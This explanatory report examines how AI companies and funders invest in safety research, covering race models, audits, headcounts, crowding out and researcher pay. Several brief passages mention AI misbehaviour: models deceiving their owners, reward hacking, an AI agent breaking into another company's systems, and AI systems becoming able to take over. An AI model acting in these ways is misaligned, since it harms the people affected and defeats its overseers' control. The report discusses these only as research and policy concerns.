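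Whether it is cheaper to take computing power from capability research or from customers depends on how companies now use their chips. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. Capability research would then be the cheaper source, even if customers could later use every chip it released. In the main scenario, though, taking the computing power from customers and using more of it early cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, within one percentage point of the result for the best rule tested that also slows capability research.

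That calculation assumes that a regulator also controls the capability share. In the race model nobody does, and companies respond to a safety minimum by taking computing power from customers to go faster. The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares for both customers and safety, which would prevent this. If safety had to get at least 25 per cent and customers at least 45, capability could get at most 30. Together, the two minimums would limit how fast companies could go, but only modestly. In Gan's model, even halving the capability share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22.

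Enforcement is another problem. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. A company that must spend 25 per cent on safety also has a strong incentive to define safety research broadly.

A direct limit on the speed of AI development avoids that question, and staff at AI companies have shown interest in one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy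 Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause.

The signers blamed "intense competitive pressure" for companies' reluctance to slow down alone. This is good evidence for the sceptics, since some of the signers run the research in question, but the belief is also convenient for them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure on them, and not only out of public spirit. Companies can sometimes stop by themselves, though a short pause after a fright is much easier than a long one. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

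A speed limit would also need protection against cheating, because a company that secretly sped up while the others slowed down would improve its chance of winning. Competition regulators tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back a product, and a national rule would not cover foreign companies. RAND, an American research institute, modelled the race between countries and found that they too have incentives to accelerate.

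Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't all neglect safety, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost when a product fails. Liability should help prevent ordinary harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, but it would do less to prevent a catastrophe that left nobody able to sue or pay.

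Companies have accepted audits more readily than any other remedy. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

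The accord also sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety, but the model can't measure how well they would work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. That would make the audits harder to avoid, but each company would still choose its own speed.

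In Gan's model, companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none of them could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read whatever came out. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo is a step in the opposite direction.

### Who would carry out the rules?

Supporters of incentives reply that every one of these rules needs skilled people. According to "Pacing the Frontier", the tools for a deliberate slowdown don't exist yet, so somebody has to invent them. The accord's outside auditors have to understand frontier models well enough to find faults that the company's own staff missed. In the AI Futures Project's example, independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which cuts the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. This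 would need assessors who make trustworthy estimates. Such people take years to train, so a government that passed a law next year would have to rely largely on researchers already in the field.

More computing power can't easily replace safety researchers. Gan assumes that a company with five times as much computing power for safety learns only about 1.6 times as fast. In the model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk in the race from 75 to 66 per cent, a slightly bigger reduction than if every company doubled the share it devotes to safety. The companies would speed up in response, but about three-quarters of the benefit would remain. Nobody knows how many extra researchers it would take to raise productivity that much. Still, even in the kind of model sceptics use, incentives could do some good while the race continues.

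Researchers also have some influence over their employers' priorities. A company trying to recruit researchers who are in short supply may have to offer them safety work, as Nicholas Carlini's reasons for joining Anthropic suggest. More than 1,200 signatures are also hard for managers to ignore, although several of the managers had signed too.

Keeping people in independent jobs may be harder than training them. A researcher on £115,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute could more than double her salary at Anthropic, even at the bottom of its advertised range. If she moved, Anthropic would decide what she worked on, and the institute would have one fewer person to check Anthropic's models.

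## How much AI companies invest in safety research, and whether outside money adds to it

Both supporters and sceptics of incentives tend to assume that AI companies do too little safety research. The companies don't fully disclose what they spend on it, so outsiders have counted staff, publications and job advertisements instead, and their estimates differ widely.

### Counting people

EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports the most detailed count, from September 2025, as about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, at 68 organisations, and about 500 in governance and policy. The person who made the count searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated the staff at each. The estimates for AI companies, based partly on research agendas and publications, were 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google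 DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

This method misses some people. It counts only 10 researchers at one university centre, although someone who works there puts the number at about 18, and it leaves out professors who study the subject without calling it AI safety. It also includes some people who perhaps don't belong, such as 25 at a Cambridge centre where only about a quarter of the work may be relevant. EA Crux Project also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks if researchers at companies and universities are included.

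In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) tried to count safety staff at the companies alone. The column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. OpenAI had about 200 of the safety staff and xAI two or three.

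OpenAI had 15 safety researchers by one count and about 200 safety staff by another made six months later. It can't have hired that fast. The larger count, from Olson's column, probably included more kinds of job, but Mentat notes that the column didn't explain its method. Safety staff could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their faults, moderators who deal with abusive users, and policy staff, but only the first two groups clearly do safety research in the sense used here.

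The percentage also depends on who else works at the company. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that research made up 12 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI in early March, while sales and related jobs made up 31 and 28 per cent. If a company's existing staff were divided in the same way as these vacancies, and 3.4 per cent of all staff were safety researchers, between a quarter and a half of its researchers would be working on safety.

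That is almost certainly too high. Vacancies show whom a company wants to hire next, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. The study also doesn't separate safety from other research, though someone could try to do so with the daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the calculation shows how the same staff can look negligible or like a large part of the research effort.

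### Counting papers

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Safety's share of publications had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

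Finke's choice of sources may explain part of the surprise. A reader pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts, and Finke agreed to add it in a later version. The study also counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a year.

A harder problem, raised by another reader, is that frontier companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models, while many still publish their safety work. A company with 100 projects, 10 of them on safety, might publish 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety would then make up 40 per cent of its publications but only 10 per cent of its research. If the company became more secretive and published only 4 of the other projects, the safety share of its publications would rise to 67 per cent, although nobody had changed what they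 work on. A rising share of safety papers could therefore mean more safety research or just more secrecy.

DeepMind publishes a lot of work on scientific applications, so the share of its papers that are about safety may understate how much of its language model research is.

Finke recommends the AI Safety Index as a much better measure. It grades companies on their practices, so it avoids some of these difficulties. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the grades don't measure how much companies invest in safety research. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) put OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers, which a company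 could do without employing more safety researchers.

### Is 3.4 per cent too little?

None of these measures shows whether companies underinvest. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so while keeping the same safety staff, their share of the workforce would fall by almost half, even though the same people would be doing the same work. A company could also raise that share by laying off its sales team, without doing any more safety work.

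A company invests too little in safety research if more of it would be worth the cost, whatever share of its staff already works on safety. Suppose each safety researcher costs $1 million a year. If ten more would prevent $8 million of harm a year, hiring them would be a waste. If they would prevent $40 million, hiring them would be worthwhile even if half the company's staff already worked on safety. Nobody outside the companies has the information to do this calculation properly, and the companies may not have it either. The best substitute is to ask who would suffer the harm and whether the company would have to pay for it.

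### When customers pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one AI provider and several competing firms that build products on its system. In the paper's example, a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking may lose business or have to pay a fine, so it has a reason to pay for a safer chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates a fee for using the system, adds its own safety training, and competes for customers.

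In the model, only the firms pay for accidents, but the provider still gains from safety because firms will pay more for an AI system that causes fewer of them.

Competition makes AI companies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A company with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although they have only moved within the industry.

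Tsoy's model rates how interchangeable the firms' products are on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are five firms, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of the accidents that training can prevent, the formulas imply that at 0.5 each firm aims for about 53 per cent more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits. At 0.8, each aims for 91 per cent more. The amount of training at 0.8 is also about 9 per cent above the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' gains from the products. But that sum doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers, so the extra training isn't necessarily wasteful.

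The provider has the opposite problem because its training benefits all five firms, but it has to bargain for a share of their gains. If it gets half the gains through subscription fees, and its data are only moderately useful for the firms' particular tasks (0.5 on another scale from 0 to 1), it collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid for more data, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

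In the model, companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are the providers, although they also sell directly to the public and may lose customers when a product misbehaves. The model therefore supports the view that frontier companies underinvest, but only for faults that customers notice and more training can fix. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main reason many people want more safety research.

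### Harm that customers don't see

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether insurers could make AI companies safer, and covers some of what Tsoy leaves out. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not finance the research. Trout argues that market forces work best against small risks and accidents caused by a product people chose to buy, and much less well against catastrophes that hurt people who didn't buy it.

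A company can't lose more than it is worth. For example, a company worth $500 billion might run a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion. A safety project that removed the risk for $20 billion would therefore be worth funding for society but not for the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay in full.

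Trout also expects companies to do too little safety research because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. A company has to pay the full cost before knowing whether the research will work, while a rival can wait and copy only what succeeds. If one project in five works and each costs $10 million, the leader spends an average of $50 million per success, while a follower might spend $1 million copying it.

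A serious accident at one AI company could damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. Every company therefore has a reason to want such accidents prevented, but also a reason to let the others pay for it.

The case that AI companies underinvest in safety research is strong for catastrophic risks and for research that competitors can copy, but fairly weak for making chatbots polite and accurate. This is an argument from incentives rather than a measurement, but it is a better guide for funders than a headcount.

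### Ten units of safety work

Even if companies do too little safety research, outside money may not increase the total. Suppose a company wants 10 units of safety work and does them itself. A foundation then pays a university to do 4 of them and publish the results. The company cuts its own work to 6, so the total is still 10. It can spend the money it saved on something else, quite possibly capability research.

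The firms in Tsoy's model behave in exactly this way towards their AI provider:

firm's own safety training = target − useful training already done by the provider

If the provider has already done more training than the target, the firm does no training of its own. The provider's work may not suit the firm's task very well, so it might take 16 units of the provider's training to replace 4 of the firm's. Total safety never falls when the provider does more, but it doesn't rise until the firms have stopped training.

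Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) worked out the general conditions for full crowding out in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*. In their model, people give to a public good and care only about how much of it there is and what they have left for themselves. If two people give 5 each, and a government taxes each of them 2 and spends the 4 on the same good, each cuts their gift to 3. Total spending on the good is still 10, and each person has still paid 5.

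Tax-funded giving leaves the total unchanged only if nobody's tax is larger than the gift they were already making. A person who gave 1 and is taxed 2 can cut their gift by only 1, so the total rises. It also rises if some of the tax comes from people who had given nothing.

Most outside money for safety research comes from people who were not already paying for companies' safety work, so these conditions don't hold exactly. A foundation's 4 units make the company better off, and it might spend some of the saving on more safety. The conditions fit much better when the companies provide the money. If OpenAI funded its grant to the Alignment Project with money it would have spent on similar safety work, the grant added nothing to the total. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its budget for outsiders to check.

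The table shows what happens to the 4 outside units under different assumptions.

| Situation | Company's work before | Company's work after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cares only about reaching its target | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Company would put a tenth of any extra money into safety | 10 | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Only half the outside work replaces something the company needs | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Company was doing less than the outsider supplies | 3 | 0 | 4 |
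| Company was not going to do this kind of work | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Outside money adds most when it funds work such as research on ideas that no current product needs, or independent tests of a company's models.

The fourth row may also matter more as philanthropic spending grows. At Anthropic's advertised salaries, Olson's 373 safety staff would cost the four companies between $130 million and $190 million a year before equity. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. To match that, the companies would have to spend about $2.7 million a year on each safety employee, including equity and computing power, which is quite possible. If they spend less, they can't offset all of the outside money even by closing their safety teams.

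How a funder pays also matters. In Tsoy's model, subsidising the provider's safety training doesn't raise total safety while the firms still do some of their own, because they cut back by the same amount. Subsidising the firms' training does raise it, because each additional unit becomes cheaper for them. Under the same assumption about data as before, halving the firms' costs raises total safety by 41 per cent. A foundation could try something similar by paying half the cost of any safety work beyond what a company did last year. It would need to know how much that was, and the company would have a strong incentive to understate it.

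### What happened with research subsidies

Economists have studied for decades whether public money replaces private spending on ordinary industrial research, an effect called crowding out. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 2000) reviewed 33 sets of results, 11 of which found that it did. These included 9 of the 19 results for individual firms or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries.

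The difference could mean that one firm's cuts are balanced by growth at others that learn from the subsidised research. But public and private spending in an industry may also rise together because the technology has become more promising. Studies of firms have a similar weakness, because governments tend to choose firms with good prospects. These firms would probably have spent more anyway, which can hide crowding out. The review criticised much of the earlier work for not dealing with this problem properly.

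Howell (2017) avoided the problem in *Financing Innovation* by comparing small companies that US Department of Energy officials had ranked just above and just below the cut-off for research grants. The two groups were much alike, except that those above the cut-off got the money. An early grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent. Later grants of up to $1 million had little effect on that chance. The early money seems to have paid for prototypes that showed investors whether the technology worked.

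Large firms can also gain from public research funding. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) covers industries in several rich countries and firms in France. It isolates the effect of public money by using changes in defence spending, which governments often make for political or military reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects. A 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to about 5 or 6 per cent more privately funded research. Firms also employed more researchers, so the extra money did not all go on higher wages.

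These results are encouraging for supporters of pooled funding, but the research they cover is only loosely comparable to AI safety. The small energy companies Howell studied were short of money, like a new safety nonprofit or a young academic but unlike OpenAI. Defence research can give a firm equipment and knowledge to use in products it sells. A safety grant might do the same if it produced a method that made models more reliable, but not if it paid for a study of whether a model would deceive its owners.

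The bigger difference is that Howell, and the firm-level studies generally, measured what happened to firms that received public funds, whereas the worry in AI safety is mainly that a company will do less because somebody else has received a grant. The industry-level studies come closer to testing this and mostly don't find crowding out, but none concerns AI safety. A direct test would need to compare companies' safety budgets before and after outsiders took up the same work, but those budgets are secret.

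### Should funders avoid what companies will do anyway?

In September 2026, some people who fund and do safety research put forward a more radical version of the crowding-out argument. They argued that a company's safety effort settles at the level its commercial interests justify, so if outsiders do work the company would have done within a few months, the company does less and the level stays about the same. They concluded that donors should fund work companies have little reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research, ways to verify that countries are complying with an AI treaty, and political campaigning.

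The second part of the same argument is that preventing small accidents through safety work may reduce the pressure for stronger measures later. Visible accidents make companies, governments and the public take AI risks more seriously, as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face did. On this view, this work could even do slight harm while AI systems are still too weak to take over, because a frightening but limited accident might persuade governments to act in time.

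The first part is a sensible rule for choosing between grants, but it is easy to apply too strictly. A few months may matter a lot if AI is improving quickly. A company may also keep its version of the work secret, or do just enough to make a model look safe, while an outside team publishes a method that every company can use. Donors who trust a company may not mind saving it money, because they expect it to spend the savings well. Even a company's own employees find it hard to predict what it will do in six months.

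The second part rests on the much stronger assumptions that governments would respond to an accident with good rules and that the accident would stay small. Even under this argument, strong controls become essential once AI systems can take over, and that could happen soon. Since nobody knows when, a funder who holds back on controls in the hope of a useful warning takes a considerable risk with other people's safety.

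### Safety work that speeds up products

Another objection is that safety research inside companies helps them build more powerful AI. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. A safety team can also make a company more attractive to idealistic recruits and more convincing to politicians. Managers can later move safety researchers to other work, and those who refuse may lose their jobs.

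Training on human preferences, which helped to produce popular chatbots, is a good example of the first effect. If such work is profitable, outside money is also more likely to crowd out the company's own spending, because the company would eventually have paid for the work itself.

A safety method can speed up a product and still reduce risk. If better monitoring cuts the chance of a serious accident from 10 to 7 per cent, and the company then releases a more capable model that adds 2 points, the risk is still down to 9 per cent. If the new model adds 4 points instead, the net effect is to raise the risk to 11 per cent. In Gan's race model, faster development cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit of more productive safety research.

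An 80,000 Hours staff member disagreed with Ellen, replying that working at a frontier company can be the best career step for some people, even in a job unrelated to safety. The organisation called the line between capability and safety research "extremely fuzzy" in its own advice, and admitted a somewhat poor record of predicting which research would help safety. Ellen answered that people who take non-safety jobs help the companies grow, whatever they hope to learn there.

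Another reply was that if a safety-minded researcher turns down a job, somebody less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. That is a reasonable defence of accepting the job, but if the company would have filled the post anyway, she can claim credit only for the difference between her work and the next candidate's, plus any influence she has on her colleagues.

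## How far money moves researchers

Even if outside money adds to total spending on safety research, it may not add many researchers. People need time to learn a new subject, and higher pay may mostly go to those already in the field. The best measurements of how researchers respond to money come from other sciences.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, with roughly $2 million to $3 million set aside for each. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used 453 of these competitions, from 2006 to 2009, to estimate what scientists want in return for changing direction. Myers measured how close each topic was to a scientist's earlier papers and looked at who applied.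 If scientists ignore a large sum for an unfamiliar topic but apply for a smaller one on a familiar topic, the difference shows how much extra money they would need to switch.

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) finds that paying scientists to change their research is very expensive, with a 30 per cent change in one scientist's work costing roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. Scientists' familiarity with the topic mattered much more than the sum on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for closeness to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

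Myers measured the grants' effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. The grants also seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

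The $4 million figure probably overstates the cost of getting an AI researcher to change subject. It pays for a laboratory, and a biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, animals and staff. A machine-learning researcher who moves from making training cheaper to detecting reward hacking can keep her programming skills and often the same models. But the finding about familiarity should apply to AI too. Funders will get more for their money by asking people to apply what they already know, as the Alignment Project did with the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris.

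### Paying to be a scientist

Researchers also accept lower pay for work they like. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers made to the same person.

In an invented example, a strong candidate has offers of $90,000 from a firm that lets its scientists publish and $110,000 from one that doesn't. A weaker candidate's equivalent offers are $60,000 and $75,000. If the strong candidate takes the publishing job and the weaker one doesn't, the publishing job appears to pay $15,000 more, even though each candidate's publishing offer was the lower one. Stern avoided this distortion by comparing offers made to the same person. The more science-oriented offers paid less, even among jobs outside universities.

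A nonprofit that lets researchers publish can therefore offer somewhat less than a company. But Stern's biologists were not choosing between a government salary and a package of salary and shares worth several times as much. In AI, the best-paid jobs also come with access to unreleased models and the most computing power, so a researcher who takes a pay cut for freedom may lose scientific opportunities too.

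### When the money goes into wages

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, examined how government research spending affected the pay of American scientists and engineers. According to Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and much of the spending went to defence. Pay rose for physicists and aeronautical engineers, but there were no similar gains for mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence.

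Most research spending is salaries. Few people can become physicists at short notice, so a large part of any increase in spending goes to existing physicists. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

How much this matters for safety research depends on the elasticity of supply. The table shows what would happen if funders doubled their total spending on safety researchers' pay.

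| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay per researcher | Rise in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |

The supply of researchers to AI safety is probably more elastic than the supply to science as a whole, because safety employers can recruit from the much larger field of machine learning. Experienced people who can lead a safety project are much scarcer, and the first two rows may be more realistic for them.

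Goolsbee also found that subsidies raise the wages that unsubsidised employers have to pay, which reduces the research they can afford. In AI, the effect depends on which employers face the higher wages. The UK's AI Security Institute may lose staff if a well-funded nonprofit bids up salaries. Higher salaries could also make capability researchers more expensive, which some donors would welcome, but frontier companies have so much money that this would hardly affect their research.

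These are mainly short-run effects. Goolsbee accepts that higher pay can eventually draw more people into science. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five US agencies and found that nondefence spending raises innovation and business productivity in the long run. People in AI safety disagree about whether the field has enough time to benefit from long-run effects.

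### Funding that tolerates failure

The terms of a grant can matter as well as its size. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators with 393 scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. The institute funds people for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is fairly forgiving at the first review. NIH grants have shorter terms and pay for a defined project.

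After adjusting for earlier achievements, the study found that the institute's investigators published 39 per cent more papers, and nearly twice as many in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had more papers that flopped. The adjustment can't account for everything the institute saw in the people it picked, so some of the difference may come from selection.

This finding supports longer grants for speculative safety research, where a one-year grant would push people towards projects they can finish in a year. The evidence is weaker for recruitment, because the investigators were already biologists and the money changed what they attempted within biology. A donor who expects very powerful AI within three years may also feel unable to wait five years for a result.

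### What employers pay

Safety researchers at nonprofits no longer always earn much less than those at companies, at least in salary. Job advertisements give a rough comparison. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists an alignment research post at OpenAI. Effective Altruism also gives the pay for research engineers at Resolution, the new nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving has promised $160 million. The other nonprofit figures come from METR, the Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* and FAR AI's *Research Scientist*.

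| Employer and post | Date of advertisement | Base salary | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | March 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, alignment research | Undated | $250,000–$445,000 | Yes |
| Resolution, research engineer working in person | 2026 | $236,000–$930,000 | No |
| METR, technical research | Undated | $250,000–$450,000 | No |
| Alignment Research Center, researcher | 2026 | $150,000–$400,000 for most people | No |
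| FAR AI, research scientist working remotely | Undated | $80,000–$175,000 | No |
| UK AI Security Institute, research scientist | Undated | £115,000 (about $153,000) | No |

The posts are similar, but Resolution's range covers five levels of seniority and its remote staff get less. University pay is harder to compare because a professor's pay also covers teaching and depends on rank. The NIH's pay scale, which many American universities use as a guide, started at $62,232 for new postdoctoral researchers in the 2025 financial year.

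Resolution pays senior engineers, the third of its five levels, $451,000 for working in person. That is slightly more than the top of OpenAI's salary range, so the remaining gap is equity. If a company pays an engineer $400,000 plus shares worth $600,000 a year, she gives up $549,000 a year by moving to that post at Resolution. If the shares lose half their value before she can sell them, she gives up $249,000. Resolution says it won't match the companies' equity.

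The best-funded nonprofits now pay much more than other safety employers. Resolution's lowest in-person salary for an engineer is well above what the UK institute offered a research scientist, so Resolution's new money puts pressure on other safety employers as well as on AI companies.

### Who has joined Resolution

Resolution can count on $108 million of the $160 million. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The organisation is a test of whether a nonprofit can offer researchers close to a company's resources without a company's priorities. At launch, it planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later advertisement for operations staff on Effective Altruism's jobs board describes growth to more than 60 in six months.

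Its leaders considered joining an AI company but stayed independent, partly because they "might need to yell" if they find that alignment is very hard. They also think safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that colleagues who join with other ideas get drawn into urgent work.

Resolution announced seven founders. Three came from the UK's AI Security Institute: its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two members of its alignment team. The other four came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured position in mathematics to work there.

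The next group to join was a team of five theorists: Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni (Gillen, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*). They will continue a line of safety research on how very capable AI systems would reason and behave, working from first principles.

None of these 12 people appears to have come directly from capability research. The largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made has so far mainly brought together people who were already working on safety. That could still be worth the money if they achieve more together, with better computing resources, than they did apart, although the UK institute has to replace its chief scientist.

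Gillen's announcement also suggests salaries were not the main attraction. It mentions colleagues who share the team's love of theory and the chance to use AI to speed up research. The team also has reservations. Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automating research might improve AI capabilities, though it probably won't, and thinks delaying superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety work.

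### Founders and mathematicians

Coefficient Giving's other big effort, Project Tailwind, is a search for people to start new safety organisations. Coefficient Giving thinks many staff at frontier companies could do more good by founding their own. *Project Tailwind* describes talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. Coefficient Giving is asking for people who care more about solving big problems than about big profits.

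That condition is sensible given what company shares are worth, and it fits the theory that outside rewards work best on people who already partly want to do the work. A bounty could help find such people, since colleagues often know who is thinking of leaving. Coefficient has not yet named anyone funded through the project, so it isn't yet possible to count how many researchers have moved because of it.

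Company staff can also work on safety without founding a new organisation. Catalyze's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations* includes the AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for frontier company employees who want to start safety projects where they already work. These employees don't have to give up equity, but their employer keeps control of the work.

Jacob Tsimerman, whose institute for mathematicians Coefficient is funding, moved in the opposite direction. Shortly after winning a Fields Medal in July 2026, he announced that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI to work on AI safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he said that AI safety is the most important question of our time and that the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning laboratory. The year before, he had co-written a paper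 on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity. He seems to have been concerned about the problem first, and then to have chosen his employer for its access to the technology.

Tsimerman will be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which is meant to make a similar move easier for others. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from people who build advanced models. Coefficient's initial $10 million is about $333,000 for each of 30 professors, a twelfth of what Myers estimates for a 30 per cent change of topic.

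The low price is plausible because visitors can try the subject for a few months while keeping a permanent job at home. But many may go home afterwards, and there are no reports yet of anyone arriving. Progress in AI may also help recruitment. Models now solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for years, including one that Tsimerman had tried, so some mathematicians may feel they have less to lose by changing subject.

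### Where the fellows go

If experienced researchers are hard to move, funders can train new ones. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer, 2001) criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking that universities would produce more of them. In AI safety, training mostly happens through fellowships that pay newcomers to do research for a few months under an experienced mentor.

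MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, reports that 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10 per cent founded a safety organisation. Its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed participants from the first four rounds. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, some of them independently.

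Those 72 were only 46 per cent of the people surveyed. The true figure would be 36 per cent if none of the others were doing such work, 63 per cent if half were, and 90 per cent if all were. People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer questions about it, so 78 per cent is more likely too high than too low. MATS is also prestigious, and graduates of shorter or remote programmes may do less well.

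A bigger problem is that people apply to MATS because they want to work on AI safety, and many would have done so without it. If, for example, 80 of 100 fellows end up in the field, and 50 of 100 equally promising people who narrowly missed a place do too, the programme has added 30 researchers. If each place cost $50,000, each additional researcher cost about $167,000. Dividing the total by all 80 fellows in the field would understate this as $62,500.

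Fellowships could measure how far money moves researchers by following applicants who just missed a place and comparing them with those who just got one, much as Howell compared energy companies on either side of a grant cut-off. Many programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so they have plenty of rejected applicants to follow, some of whom must be almost indistinguishable from those accepted.

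### Many applicants and few mentors

AI safety fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. The most detailed count of technical safety researchers, from September 2025, found about 600. Yet organisations have trouble hiring, and some fellowships don't fill all their places.

Both can be true because juniors and seniors do different jobs. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS were extremely selective. They had too few experienced researchers to supervise new hires, so they looked for people who could contribute without much supervision. New graduates can't fill those posts, however many graduates there are.

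A field with 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors has room for 300 juniors, whether 500 or 5,000 apply. Higher stipends would attract more applicants but create no more places. If ten seniors leave for jobs in which they supervise nobody, 30 places disappear. If 20 seniors instead supervise full-time, and can then take eight juniors each, the field gains 100 places but loses those seniors' own research.

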